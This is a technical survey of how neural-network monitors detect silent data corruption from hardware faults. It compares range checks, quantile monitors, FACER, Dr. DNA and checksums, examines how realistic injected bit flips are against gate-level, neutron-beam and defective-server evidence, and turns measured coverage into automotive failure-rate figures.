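An activation monitor learns the typical distribution of a layer's values and raises an alarm when the distribution looks unusual. A range check compares activations with two fixed limits per layer. The monitor can also detect errors that leave every value within those limits, such as a block of zeros that leaves a layer with far more zeros than usual. It also avoids the second computation that duplication requires.

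It is difficult to decide what counts as unusual because healthy activations also vary from image to image. Engineers usually inject faults and adjust the monitor until it separates harmful runs from healthy ones. The monitor's measured coverage then depends on which faults they inject.

### Counting active neurons

Köylü, Reinbrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Deterministic and Statistical Strategies to Protect ANNs against Fault Injection Attacks*, describe a monitor that uses one number per layer, the share of neurons with an output above zero. AlexNet's first layer has 290,400 outputs, so if 100,000 of them are positive, the share is 0.344. They recorded the mean and standard deviation of each layer's share on 1,000 fault-free images. Their preferred version for AlexNet raises an alarm if the share in any layer in the second half of the network is more than three standard deviations from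 that layer's mean.

They report coverage above 96 per cent, but they count a harmless fault that raises no alarm as covered. They also report how often the faults changed the top label, so one can calculate the detection coverage:

| Network | Random faults in weights or biases | Published coverage | Runs with a changed label | Share of those runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 99.2% | 1.7% | 53% |
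| AlexNet | 10 | 96.9% | 14.0% | 78% |
| VGG | 1 | 99.2% | 2.2% | 64% |
| GoogleNet | 1 | 99.7% | 3.0% | 90% |

In the first row, 17 of 1,000 runs were harmful, and the monitor detected nine of them (53 per cent). Because so few runs were harmful, the 95 per cent interval for this detection rate is wide, from about 28 to 77 per cent. The monitor also raised an alarm on 1.6 per cent of healthy images.

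Köylü and colleagues also tested a method for faults that stay in the weights. They stored the network's output scores for one reference image, ran that image again later and compared the scores. This caught all but one of the harmful faults across nine test series. Running this check after every image doubles the running time, so they suggest using it only to confirm alarms from the activation monitor. That would remove the false alarms, but any faults the activation monitor misses would still go undetected.

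### Sums, quantiles and a decision tree

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, describe a monitor that records more about each layer. It works in five steps:

1. Add up all the values in each feature map. A layer with 256 feature maps yields 256 sums.
2. Take 11 quantiles of these sums: the smallest, the value that 10 per cent of them lie below, the value that 20 per cent lie below, and so on up to the largest.
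3. Look up the lowest and highest value that each quantile reached in fault-free runs on a fifth of the training images.
4. Convert each quantile into a score between 0 and 1 that shows how far it is outside those bounds.
5. Pass the scores to a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no comparisons that ends in a verdict.

For a quantile q with bounds a and b, the score is

½ + ½ tanh((q − b) / |b|) if q is at least a

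½ + ½ tanh((a − q) / |a|) if q is below a

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the bounds are 100 and 400, a quantile of 300 scores 0.38 and one of 800 scores 0.88. A quantile of 50, which is below the lower bound, scores 0.73, and one of 10³⁷ scores 1.

The monitor relies on hardware faults and image noise disturbing activations in different ways. A flipped exponent bit usually makes a few activations enormous, which Geissler and colleagues call a peak shift. In the layer with the fault, only the top quantile jumps, and the error reaches the other quantiles in later layers. Noise in the camera image changes many activations slightly, which they call a bulk shift. It moves several quantiles a little, starting in the first layer. The tree can therefore also identify the probable cause, and an engineer can see which comparisons led to the result.

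The experiments covered three object detectors and two classifiers in FP32. The hardware faults were single bit flips in weights or activations. The input faults were noise, blur and reduced contrast, each at three strengths. For the detectors, a run counted as silent data corruption (SDC) only if it had more false or missed objects than without the fault, so a fault that only removed a false object did not count. In the table, recall is the share of SDCs from hardware or input faults that raised any alarm.

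| Network | Images | Precision and recall with all quantiles | Quantiles kept (layers) | Precision and recall after the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yolov3 | Coco | 96.1%, 98.4% | 2 (2) | 93.4%, 96.7% |
| Yolov3 | Kitti | 97.4%, 99.2% | 3 (2) | 92.0%, 96.8% |
| SSD | Coco | 96.6%, 98.3% | 3 (3) | 94.9%, 95.9% |
| SSD | Kitti | 96.2%, 98.6% | 2 (2) | 92.1%, 98.2% |
| RetinaNet | Coco | 96.9%, 98.0% | 2 (2) | 96.5%, 98.2% |
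| RetinaNet | Kitti | 97.5%, 98.7% | 2 (2) | 95.9%, 98.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 97.6%, 99.4% | 3 (3) | 96.7%, 99.5% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 97.3%, 99.0% | 4 (3) | 95.0%, 98.8% |

Yolov3 has 75 convolutional layers and therefore 825 quantiles, but using just two quantiles gave nearly the same result as using all of them. Geissler and colleagues chose the two by ranking the quantiles by importance in the tree and retraining with only the best ones. In most networks, one of the chosen quantiles had to come from a layer near the end, because a monitor can't detect faults that occur after the last layer it reads. The other usually came from a layer in the first half and helped distinguish input faults from hardware faults.

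The reduced monitor added 0.3 to 1.6 per cent to the running time of the object detectors, but 10.7 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.8 per cent for AlexNet. AlexNet does far less arithmetic per image than Yolov3, one of the detectors, so the same monitoring takes up a larger share of its running time. Geissler and colleagues attribute the classifiers' higher overhead to their smaller number of parameters, but that can't explain AlexNet's result, because it has about 60 million parameters, as many as Yolov3.

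False alarms may be a bigger obstacle than running time. For each kind of fault, the monitor wrongly assigned 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of all other runs to that kind. If it misclassified fault-free runs at similar rates, even 0.2 per cent would mean a false alarm every five seconds at 100 images a second.

### Tracing every feature map

The sums come from feature-map tracing, an earlier method that keeps all of them. Gauerhof's *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* reprints a 2020 paper on one version, FACER, which he developed with Christoph Schorn. FACER passes the sums from every layer to a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, which classifies the run as normal or anomalous. The small network can use separate sets of weights for noisy images, unfamiliar objects and hardware faults. FACER needs to compute the sums only once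 for all three checks.

For one of the image classifiers in the paper, FACER reads 5,794 sums, so FACER's first layer alone needs about 371,000 weights, compared with about 600,000 in the whole classifier. The additional arithmetic is small because FACER uses each weight once per image, but the weights also take up memory in which bits can flip. Geissler and colleagues found that their quantile monitor, even with all quantiles, was faster than tracing in every network except AlexNet, because tracing has to store much more data.

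### Dr. DNA and the history of single neurons

Jiao, Lin and colleagues, in *Silent Data Corruptions in AI Systems*, summarise Dr. DNA, a monitor that Meta researchers published in 2024. It follows a random selection of neurons in each layer. Before deployment, it records a histogram of each neuron's values on healthy inputs, a histogram for all the selected neurons in the layer together, and the layer's highest and lowest values. In service, it adds up three scores with different weights:

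- how rare the current value is in that neuron's own histogram
- how far the layer's current distribution is from the recorded one, measured by how much of one histogram has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other
- whether any value is outside the recorded range.

If the total is well above the totals from healthy runs, the monitor stops the inference and raises an alarm.

Across ten vision models and four error models, Dr. DNA detected 95 per cent of SDCs on average and more than 90 per cent in every case, with a false-positive rate of 3 per cent. A simple check of minimum and maximum values detected 73 per cent, with 7 per cent false positives. A version of Dr. DNA without the scores for individual neurons detected only 16 per cent. Most of the detection therefore seems to depend on the individual neurons' histograms, probably because a neuron's range is much narrower than its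 layer's, so a value of 100 may be normal for the layer but abnormal for that neuron.

Dr. DNA's 73 per cent is far below the roughly 99 per cent recall that Geissler and colleagues measured for range checks in 2021. The two tests used different models and faults, so the gap might be much smaller in another test.

Jiao and colleagues give running times only for the repair that follows an alarm. Clipping the activations adds less than 3 per cent to the running time, while replacing each abnormal activation with a random value from its healthy histogram adds up to 18 per cent.

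### Reading only the output scores

*ESupNNet*, published in September 2026, describes a monitor that needs no access to the hidden layers. It checks the scores that the network gives each class for combinations that are unusual for the highest-scoring class. In a small demonstration, a flipped bit made a digit classifier misclassify a handwritten 5 as a 7. For a real 7, that network normally gives 6 the lowest score, but in the faulty run the score for 6 was among the highest. The pattern of scores still resembled that of a 5.

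For realistic networks, a small neural network learns these patterns. It adds between 0.3 and 1.1 per cent to the number of parameters. The fault model is a single bit flip in a weight or bias stored as a 16-bit fixed-point number, which can't exceed 32 in magnitude. Range checks are weak in such formats, so the results are notable:

| Network | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.3% | 3.8% |
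| EfficientNetV2-Small | 95.4% | 2.6% |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 91.5% | 12.0% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 93.7% | 7.2% |
| MNASNet | 94.2% | 7.6% |

Precision was between 88 and 97 per cent, but half of the test runs were harmful by design. If only one faulty run in a hundred were harmful, the monitor's precision on ResNet-50 would fall from 96 to about 20 per cent.

The test also used only images that the undamaged network classified correctly. In service, the monitor will process images that the network misclassifies without any hardware fault, and these may well have unusual scores. An alarm on such an image would be useful to the driver, but it would not be evidence of a hardware fault.

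### Training and testing on the same faults

*ESupNNet*'s training and test runs came from the same fault injector. Repeating the experiment ten times with different random selections of runs hardly changed the results. This shows that there was enough data, but every selection contained the same kind of fault, so the repeats are not evidence that the monitor works on other kinds.

Geissler and colleagues' 2023 study has the same limitation, and it also changed the mixture of faults. Only 1 to 3 per cent of random bit flips caused SDCs, too few to train the tree well, so they added 500 rounds of injections in only the three highest exponent bits. Leaving out the mantissa probably did little harm, since their 2021 experiments had found no SDCs from mantissa flips. But the added rounds also left out the sign bit and the five lowest exponent bits, where the 2021 experiments did find some SDCs.

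Adding flips in the highest exponent bits can raise the measured recall without any change to the monitor. Suppose 10,000 random flips cause 200 SDCs, half of them through the three highest exponent bits. The monitor catches 99 per cent of that half and 70 per cent of the other, so its recall is 84.5 per cent. If an engineer then adds 50,000 flips in those three bits, they cause about 5,300 more SDCs at the same rate per flip, and the pooled recall rises to 98.5 per cent. Weighting the results by fault class would correct this, but Geissler and colleagues don't break their figures down by bit.

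The extra flips can raise or lower precision. They increase the proportion of harmful runs, which raises it, but a harmless flip in a high exponent bit can push a sum far outside its bounds and cause a false alarm, which lowers it.

Reweighting can't correct what the monitor has learned. If nearly all the hardware faults in the training data produce enormous values, the tree learns to recognize hardware faults by enormous values. The search for the smallest set of quantiles then discards any quantile that doesn't help identify those faults or corrupted images, possibly including a low quantile that would have revealed a block of zeros. So the finding that two quantiles are enough may partly reflect how similar the injected faults were.

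### What a fair test would hold out

The FACER paper shows how large the effect can be, though with image noise rather than hardware faults. Schorn and Gauerhof trained the monitor on eight kinds of noise, then retrained it without the kind they were about to test. They measured the probability that a noisy image gets a higher anomaly score than a clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

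| Kind of noise tested | Included in training | Left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 1.00 | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Low contrast | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| Excessive brightness | 1.00 | 0.64 to 0.73 |

Detection of Gaussian noise didn't drop, because three similar kinds of noise were still in the training data. When the monitor was trained only on blur or only on low contrast, which both remove fine detail, and tested on kinds of noise that add detail, the probability was mostly close to zero. The monitor rated the noisy images as more normal than clean ones.

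A monitor for hardware faults needs the same treatment in at least four respects.

Tung and colleagues found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors in their gate-level simulations of a GPU, so a monitor trained on single flips should be tested on errors with several wrong bits. *ESupNNet* includes such a test, with one bit in a million flipped, or several hundred flips in ResNet-50. The monitor's accuracy fell by 4 to 16 percentage points for four of the networks and rose by 18 points for ResNet-50. The rise is probably less impressive than it looks. If accuracy means the share of correct verdicts, a monitor that always raises an alarm scores almost 100 per cent when nearly every output is wrong.

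Geissler and colleagues injected faults only into convolutional layers, and their monitor reads only the outputs of those layers. About 96 per cent of AlexNet's weights are in the three fully connected layers after the last convolution, where the monitor can't detect faults. Its recall of 99 per cent for AlexNet therefore doesn't apply to most of the network's weights.

An engineer could train the monitor on flips in the high exponent bits and test it on flips in the sign bit and the lower exponent bits. FACER's results suggest doing the reverse for the final product, because training on the mildest noise worked for all strengths. Training on the strongest noise lowered the average score on the mildest noise to 0.90, with the worst kind of noise scoring 0.70.

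For the main hardware tests, Geissler and colleagues injected 100 random faults for each of 100 images, then used two thirds of the data for training and one third for testing. If they divided the data by run rather than by image, the tree's training data included the test images with other faults. A stricter test would train the monitor on Coco's everyday photographs and test it on Kitti's street scenes, which would also show how many false alarms the change in images causes.

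Engineers can avoid part of the problem by setting the threshold from fault-free steps alone. *TrainSDC* (2026) does this for a monitor of language-model training that checks activations and recomputes part of the attention step. In 1,628 further fault-free steps, the monitor raised one alarm. For faults that corrupted 100,000 values at once, it detected 86 per cent in one model and 78 per cent in the other. For faults that corrupted ten values, it detected 43 and 41 per cent. These are shares of all injected faults, including harmless ones, so they aren't detection coverages. But they show that the result depends strongly on the size of the error, which a single pooled recall would hide.

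### Separating hardware faults from bad images

A monitor that flags both corrupted images and hardware faults is useful in a car, because the car shouldn't trust the network's output in either case. But a high overall recall may come mostly from detecting corrupted images. Using all quantiles, Geissler and colleagues' monitor for RetinaNet on Coco flagged 98.0 per cent of all SDCs, but it correctly identified only 90.6 per cent of those from memory faults. The monitor may have flagged some of the other 9.4 per cent under the wrong label, so its hardware coverage is between 90.6 and 100 per cent.

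Whether it matters that a monitor mistakes a bad image for a hardware fault depends on the response to the alarm. Reloading the weights and repeating the inference can remove a hardware error, but it doesn't help with fog or a dirty lens. An operator looking for defective chips also needs to tell the two apart, because almost all alarms in service will come from bad images.

An engineer can measure hardware coverage separately by running each image, and a noisy copy of it, with and without the fault. A hardware fault counts as detected only if the monitor raises an alarm in the faulty run but not in the matching fault-free run. Otherwise, a monitor that raises an alarm on every foggy image would seem to detect every hardware fault that occurs in fog.

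## Whether injected faults resemble real hardware faults

Most fault-injection campaigns flip one random bit of one number to represent a typical hardware fault. Sun and colleagues, for example, injected one-bit faults to find the layers of a language model that most need protection. This method assumes that a real fault changes only one bit of one value and is equally likely to hit any bit. Engineers can test these assumptions by simulating a chip gate by gate, exposing real chips to a particle beam, or examining machines that went wrong in service.

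### Stuck wires in a simulated GPU

Tung and colleagues spent more than three million simulator hours on their gate-level study of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. They reduced the chip to two of its multiprocessors, the blocks in which a GPU does its computing, and wrote 63 small programs that add, multiply or compute matrix products. The inputs were random numbers and standard test patterns. In each run, they held one wire at 0 or 1 throughout. To save time, they first dropped faults that a program's data couldn't trigger. For one program, this left 1,507 of 6,925 faults to simulate.

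About 25,000 runs ended in silent data corruption (SDC) and 28,000 in a hang or a detected unrecoverable error. The SDC runs produced 600 million wrong values. Of these, 50.68 per cent had become zero, 48.31 per cent were other valid numbers, and 1.01 per cent were NaN or infinite. NaN and infinity are rare because they require every exponent bit to be 1.

Of the wrong values that were still valid numbers, fewer than 40 per cent differed from the correct value in just one bit. Single-bit flips made up less than a fifth of all wrong values. Low bits flipped more often than high ones, and exponent bits flipped least often, which Tung and colleagues attribute to the exponent circuits being simpler than the mantissa circuits. A campaign that chooses bits uniformly will therefore inject too many exponent flips, which are the flips that range checks catch best.

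The wrong values also formed patterns. They often recurred at every fourth, eighth or sixteenth position in the output, probably because a GPU runs its threads in groups of 32 that share circuits. What a fault did depended heavily on where it was:

| Location of the stuck wire | How much output it corrupted | Typical wrong values |
|---|---|---|
| Control logic | Often 20 to 75% of one multiprocessor's output | Mostly zeros |
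| First-level cache and data buffers | A large share, because many values pass through | Mostly valid numbers |
| Arithmetic units | Usually a small share | Mostly valid numbers, with more NaNs and infinities from the matrix units |

A flip in one tensor element resembles, at best, a fault in the last row. Such faults are common because arithmetic units take up most of the chip's area, but each control fault does far more damage.

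### Wrong values are not faults

The 1.01 per cent is a share of wrong values, so it doesn't give the share of faults that a check for NaN and infinity would catch. Each silent corruption contained 24,000 wrong values on average, and a single NaN among them would be enough to raise an alarm. The published shares don't show how the six million special values were distributed across faults. If they were spread evenly, every fault would produce about 240 of them and the check would catch every fault. If they all came from a few faults in the matrix units, the check would miss nearly every fault.

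Large outputs also dominate the shares. The programs' outputs ranged from 1.8 kilobytes to 64 megabytes. A fault that corrupts half of the largest output adds about eight million wrong values, the same number as 18,000 faults that each corrupt all of the smallest output.

The high share of zeros may partly reflect the test programs. Their output memory started as all zeros, so a result the GPU never wrote counted as a value turned to zero. Inference software often reuses memory without clearing it. A missing write would then leave an old number in place, perhaps an activation from the previous request, and a range check would not flag it.

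Tung and colleagues chose stuck wires because commercial simulators generally don't support more accurate models, such as small delays or shorts between neighbouring wires. They argue that the choice matters little, since most local defects reach the output along the same paths and cause similar errors. That seems reasonable for the form of the errors but not for their timing, because the study covers only permanently stuck wires, while at least one of ByteDance's defective GPUs went wrong in only one replay in a hundred million. The study also didn't run a complete network, so it can't show which wrong values would have changed a network's answer.

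### Neutron beams

A beam test needs no assumption about which bits flip. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) exposed two NVIDIA GPUs, a K40 and a V100, to neutron beams in Britain and the United States. The GPUs ran object detectors, a classifier and plain matrix multiplications. The beams were hundreds of millions of times stronger than the natural neutron flux at sea level, but fewer than one run in 1,000 went wrong, so each error almost certainly came from a single particle.

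In most cases, a single particle corrupted several entries of a matrix product. Sometimes the wrong entries lay along one row or column, and sometimes they filled a rectangle, which Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues trace to faults in scheduling or synchronising threads. When they instead flipped single bits in the results of instructions, exactly one entry was wrong every time. Multiplications in the V100's matrix units produced more single-entry errors than multiplications in ordinary instructions, so single-bit flips may represent real faults somewhat better in newer software, which relies on those units.

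Error-correcting codes (ECC) raised the share of silent data corruptions (SDCs) that were critical, meaning that they changed the detected objects. The share rose from 8 to 61 per cent in the detector YOLOv1 and from 5 to 25 per cent in Faster R-CNN, another detector. ECC had removed bit flips in memory, which mostly did little harm, and left the faults in the logic. The paper reports that ECC cut YOLOv1's SDC rate by 21 per cent, but critical errors would then have become six times as frequent. If the rate instead fell to 21 per cent of its value without ECC, they became only 1.6 times as frequent, which fits better with the paper's conclusion that ECC does little about critical errors.

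Fault-injection campaigns that flip single bits in stored weights do not realistically represent faults on a GPU with ECC, because the hardware corrects single-bit errors in memory.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues extended NVBitFI, the tool that corrupts registers in a running GPU program, to imitate the beam in software. Their version can flip one bit, replace a result with a random number, or replace one result in each of a group's 32 threads with a random number or zero. They injected 2,000 faults of each kind into YOLOv3. The mixture of fault kinds caused critical errors 3.53 times as often as single-bit flips did in FP16, and 8.66 times as often in FP32. It also came close to the beam's share of critical errors, 21 per cent in FP16 and 27 per cent in FP32.

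The agreement with the beam is weaker evidence than it looks. The campaign injected equal numbers of the four kinds of fault, although nobody had measured how often each occurs, and a different mixture would have given a different result. The campaign also used test images on which the beam had already caused critical errors, which probably makes injected faults look more harmful than they would be on average. But this selection applied to all four kinds, so it doesn't explain why single flips did so much less damage than the mixture.

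Single-bit flips gave better predictions in an earlier comparison. In *Demystifying GPU Reliability* (2021), Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues predicted the failure rates of 15 programs, two of them neural networks. They measured how often each type of circuit failed in the beam, multiplied this by the share of single-bit flips that changed the program's output, and adjusted for how heavily the program used the circuit. In most cases the predicted rate of silent data corruption was within a factor of five of the measured rate, though it was too low in 25 of 38 comparisons.

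The two networks were among the harder cases to predict. On the K40 without ECC, the measured rate was 12 times the predicted rate for YOLOv2 but only a seventh of it for YOLOv3. Predictions for crashes were much less accurate, as the beam caused between 60 and 46,700 times as many as predicted, depending on the GPU and whether ECC was on. This is because most crashes start in circuits that the injector can't reach.

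Single flips can give a rough idea of how often a GPU's output is wrong if someone has measured the circuits in a beam, but they may badly understate how wrong it is. Neither study tested a monitor, so single flips could either overstate or understate detection coverage. A fault that corrupts a whole rectangle of values does more harm than one flip, but it also gives a checksum or range check more chances to detect it.

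### Faulty machines from a data centre

Neutrons cause transient faults, but the most direct evidence about defects comes from defective machines. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. They paired each with a healthy server and trained the same language model on both. Their compiler fixed the order of every operation, and all healthy servers gave identical results, so any difference had to come from the hardware.

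In one experiment, they compared the two nodes after every attention block and every feed-forward block of a 16-layer model in bfloat16. They then overwrote the faulty node's output with the healthy one, so that each block started from correct inputs. Nine of the 15 nodes made errors in the forward pass, the part of training that does the same arithmetic as inference. These are the results for the attention blocks:

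| Node | Wrong values per billion | Largest average relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 28,900,000 | 318 |
| 10 | 4,780,000 | 1,120 |
| 1 | 15,500 | 99 |
| 9 | 11,000 | 119 |
| 7 | 2,130 | 43 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 13.5 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 14 | 0.06 | 1.1 |

The last column gives the highest average relative error of any block in the run, counting only the wrong values. A relative error of 1 means that a value is off by its own size, as when it becomes zero. An error of 1,000 isn't necessarily large in absolute terms, because it could mean that 0.0001 became 0.1.

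These figures look very different from those of a typical injection campaign. Flipping the top exponent bit of a small bfloat16 number multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Even one such value among the 16.8 million in a block's output would have raised the average far above 1,120. So none of the nine nodes can have produced such a value at the end of a block in a forward pass, although attention may have hidden enormous values that arose inside it. In the backward pass, which is used only in training, errors on one node reached about 10¹³.

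In Geissler and colleagues' experiments, a range check caught nearly all harmful weight faults in FP32, and nearly all of those were flips of the top exponent bit. A monitor could have a recall of 99 per cent in such a campaign and still miss many of the errors these nine machines produced. But nine is a small sample, and machines with more severe faults may have crashed and been sent for repair by another route.

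### Why the checksum stayed silent

Ma and colleagues added checksums to every linear layer of an eight-layer model and trained it on the 15 faulty nodes. The checksums raised frequent alarms on only one node, Node 14, and few or none on the others.

One explanation is that the errors were too small to exceed the allowance for rounding. Ma and colleagues estimate that the errors on Node 10 would change a row's checksum by a factor of only about five. But their allowance was very generous. They used the classical threshold, which multiplies Ku (the sum length times the rounding unit) by the largest row sum of absolute values in each matrix. For random 4,096 × 4,096 matrices like those in Khosla's experiment, this threshold is about 2,000, although a typical entry of the product is only about 21. Khosla's measured threshold corresponds to a difference of 13, even though that experiment used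 bfloat16, which rounds much more coarsely than the FP32 that Ma and colleagues used. So the test shows that a checksum with a worst-case threshold misses these faults, but a measured threshold might have caught many more.

Another explanation is that the check itself made the errors less frequent. Adding checksums slows the computation down, and the nodes made fewer errors when they were less busy. Three of the 15 nodes made no errors in the block-by-block comparison, which constantly interrupts the computation, but all 15 showed at least tiny differences when Ma and colleagues synchronised them only once per training step. Zheng and colleagues saw the same effect at ByteDance, where heavy instrumentation lowered the error rates of two defective GPUs. A fault injector, by contrast, corrupts the chosen bit however busy the chip is.

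The errors may also have arisen outside the matrix multiplications. In ByteDance's data, plain matrix multiplication was the first operation to go wrong on only 17.3 per cent of 23 defective GPUs. Others first went wrong in normalisation, fused attention routines, or moving data.

Nobody checked which nodes made errors while the checksum was running, so "one of 15" can't be read as a detection coverage of 7 per cent. The checksum test also used FP32, whereas the block comparison used bfloat16, and a defect can affect one format and not another. Zheng and colleagues examined four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication. All four computed correctly in bfloat16 and FP16, but three failed in FP32. The format alone may not explain Node 14's frequent alarms, however. The node hardly ever made errors in the block-by-block comparison, but its gradients were wrong at every step when the nodes synchronised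 only once per training step, also in bfloat16.

The sizes of the errors and the weakness of the threshold probably carry over to inference, because the checksums covered the forward pass as well as the backward pass. The error rates may not, because these faults depended on load, and generating text one token at a time puts less load on the arithmetic units than training does. Inference may also use INT8 or other formats in which nobody tested these nodes. Ma and colleagues' finding about drifting weights doesn't apply to inference, because the weights don't change.

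### Detectors tested on both real and injected faults

Zheng and colleagues provide a rare direct comparison, since they tested the same detectors on defective GPUs and on injected faults, which they made by changing tensor values during training:

| Detector | Defective GPUs found | Injected faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the loss or the size of the gradients | 25% | 16 to 17% |
| Checking the optimiser's running averages against bounds | 50% | 33% |
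| Replaying the work on two groups of GPUs and comparing | 100% | 91% |

Here the injected faults were harder to catch. One likely reason is that a defective GPU errs repeatedly, which gives a detector more chances. The sample of defective GPUs also included only those that engineers had noticed and confirmed, so the middle column omits any GPU whose errors were too subtle to attract attention. The engineers confirmed these GPUs partly by using the replay system in the last row, which makes its 100 per cent result partly circular.

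The first two detectors work only in training, but the table is still a reason not to assume that a realistic test will give a lower score than an artificial one.

The GPUs also differed greatly. Zheng and colleagues ran the same FP32 multiplication on three of them with inputs of different sizes. The average error was below 0.001 on one GPU and on the order of 10,000 on another. The GPU with the small errors produced them only for inputs in certain ranges. A campaign that injects faults independently of the data can't reproduce this dependence on inputs. The dependence matters for coverage because a particular defect may be visible to a monitor only on unusual inputs.

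### One detector under two mixes of bits

The table uses the weighted-coverage formula to show how much the choice of bits can affect the result. It applies Khosla's catch rates for single flips in bfloat16 to two mixes of bits. In the first, all 16 bits are equally likely to flip. In the second, the probability falls linearly from the lowest bit to the highest, so the lowest bit flips 16 times as often as the sign bit. The second mix is invented to follow the direction of Tung and colleagues' results, because they give no distribution for results stored in bfloat16.

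| Bits | Caught | Share of flips, all bits equal | Share of flips, low bits favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 78% | 6.3% | 0.7% |
| Upper half of exponent | 83% | 25.0% | 10.3% |
| Lower half of exponent | 69% | 25.0% | 22.1% |
| Upper four mantissa bits | 5% | 25.0% | 33.8% |
| Lowest three mantissa bits | 0% | 18.8% | 33.1% |
| All flips | | 44% caught | 26% caught |

The same detector, with the same threshold, catches 44 per cent of all flips when every bit is equally likely to flip, but 26 per cent when most flips are in the low bits. Detection coverage, however, counts only flips that change the output. Suppose that 10 per cent of flips in the upper exponent bits change the output, compared with 1 per cent in the lower exponent bits and the sign, 0.1 per cent in the upper mantissa and 0.01 per cent in the lowest bits. Coverage is then 81 per cent when every bit is equally likely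 to flip and 78 per cent when most flips are in the low bits. It falls so little because the flips that the detector misses rarely change the output.

The distortion in coverage from an unrealistic mix of bits therefore depends on what counts as a wrong output. It may be small if only a wrong label or a failed task counts, but if any changed token counts, low bits matter more and the result moves towards the 44 and 26 per cent in the table.

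No row of the table represents faults that set values to zero. Zeroing one entry changes the checksum by the size of that entry, and slightly more than half of the entries in these random matrices are larger than Khosla's threshold of 13. The checksum detects a fault that zeroes 16 entries in one row about 88 per cent of the time, and a fault that zeroes 16 entries in each of two rows about 98 per cent of the time. So a campaign that zeroes one value at a time would underestimate the checksum's detection rate.

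### The case for simple flips

Single-bit flips are still useful because they require few resources, and anyone with the model and a list of locations can repeat the experiment exactly. A gate-level study needs the manufacturer's design files, and a beam test needs time at one of a few facilities.

Single-bit flips are also a good model of some real faults. For the K40 and V100, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues expected only about 2 per cent of particle-induced upsets in the register file to change more than one bit of a word. Faults that start in logic may also become flipped bits. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), a beam test of a small network on a programmable chip, concentrates on upsets in stored bits, partly because brief pulses in the logic are hard to isolate and end up as one or more wrong bits in memory anyway. Single-bit flips are a much better model for an embedded accelerator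 without ECC than for a data-centre GPU with it.

Some kinds of defective processor produce mostly single-bit errors. According to Tung and colleagues, the Alibaba study of CPUs found that 72 to 98 per cent of the flips were single-bit. The figure of under 40 per cent comes from simulated defects in one GPU design.

Simple bit flips are fair for comparing two versions of the same monitor, such as a range check with and without a 10 per cent margin, because any bias in the faults affects both versions in much the same way. They are less reliable for comparing different kinds of monitor. In FP32, single flips favour range checks because most harmful flips produce enormous values. Checksums would do better than range checks if the fault produced a block of zeros, but a fault outside the matrix multiplications could put range checks ahead again.

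Tung and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the speed of software injection. The engineer chooses which part of the chip is faulty and divides the layer's output into blocks that match the GPU's groups of threads. Within each block, the injector corrupts values at the intervals seen in the gate-level simulation. It draws each corrupted value's outcome (zero, NaN, infinity or a set of flipped bits) from the distribution for that part of the chip.

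This would give a monitor much more varied faults to detect, including the zeros that ordinary campaigns leave out. The engineer would still have to decide how often each part of the chip fails in service. For AI accelerators, the best public evidence is Ma and colleagues' 15 nodes and ByteDance's 23 GPUs, which are too few and too different from one another to estimate those rates reliably.

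## From a measured coverage to a safety claim

A campaign may show that a monitor flags 99 per cent of silent data corruptions (SDCs). A car maker needs a claim about how often failures happen, for example that hardware faults cause an unflagged dangerous output less than once in 100 million hours. Nobody can establish that by driving, because by the 3/n rule it would take 300 million hours without such an output to reach 95 per cent confidence, or about 34,000 years with one car. Littlewood and Strigini described the general problem in 1993, using airliners as their example, and *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by Strigini, applies it to self-driving cars. Engineers therefore calculate the rate from quantities they can measure.

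### The residual failure rate

The calculation is a product of three factors:

residual rate = λ × s × (1 − c)

Here λ is the raw fault rate in FIT, s is the share of faults that cause a dangerous SDC, and c is the monitor's coverage of those SDCs. If λ is 1,000 FIT and s is 1 per cent, the chip produces dangerous SDCs at 10 FIT. Coverage of 99 per cent leaves a residual rate of 0.1 FIT, while coverage of 90 per cent leaves 1 FIT, which is ten times as high.

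Li and colleagues published enough data in 2017 to try this on a real design, the Eyeriss accelerator scaled to a newer manufacturing process. They assumed 20.49 FIT per megabit of storage. The buffers that hold filter weights add up to 4.6 megabits, so λ is about 95 FIT, and 4.13 per cent of the flips there changed the answer of the classifier NiN, which gives 3.9 FIT. (The paper lists the size of these buffers in kilobytes, but its failure rates follow only if the figures are kilobits.)

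This table adds up all four kinds of buffer and treats every changed top label as dangerous. The two coverages are hypothetical because Li and colleagues didn't test their range check in the 16-bit fixed-point format used for these rates.

| Network | No monitor | 90% coverage | 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 3.2 FIT | 0.32 FIT | 0.03 FIT |
| NiN | 3.9 FIT | 0.39 FIT | 0.04 FIT |
| ConvNet | 157 FIT | 15.7 FIT | 1.6 FIT |

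Li and colleagues cite a limit of 10 FIT for the strictest automotive level. ConvNet, a small network with ten classes, meets this limit with 99 per cent coverage but not with 90 per cent. The other two networks meet it without a monitor. But the limit applies to the whole system-on-chip, and the accelerator is a small part of that. If the accelerator were allowed only 1 FIT, AlexNet would need 69 per cent coverage and ConvNet 99.4 per cent.

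The raw rate is also uncertain, because Li and colleagues extrapolated it from measurements on an older process after correcting what they took to be a mistake in the published figure. They also left out control logic, main memory and the host processor. In a later study by He and colleagues, global control signals contributed most of the failures in NVIDIA's accelerator, so the true totals for Eyeriss may be considerably higher.

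### Six premises

Anyone who puts a measured coverage into this formula, and calls the result a safety figure, relies on six premises:

1. The injected faults represent those of real chips.
2. The sample is large enough.
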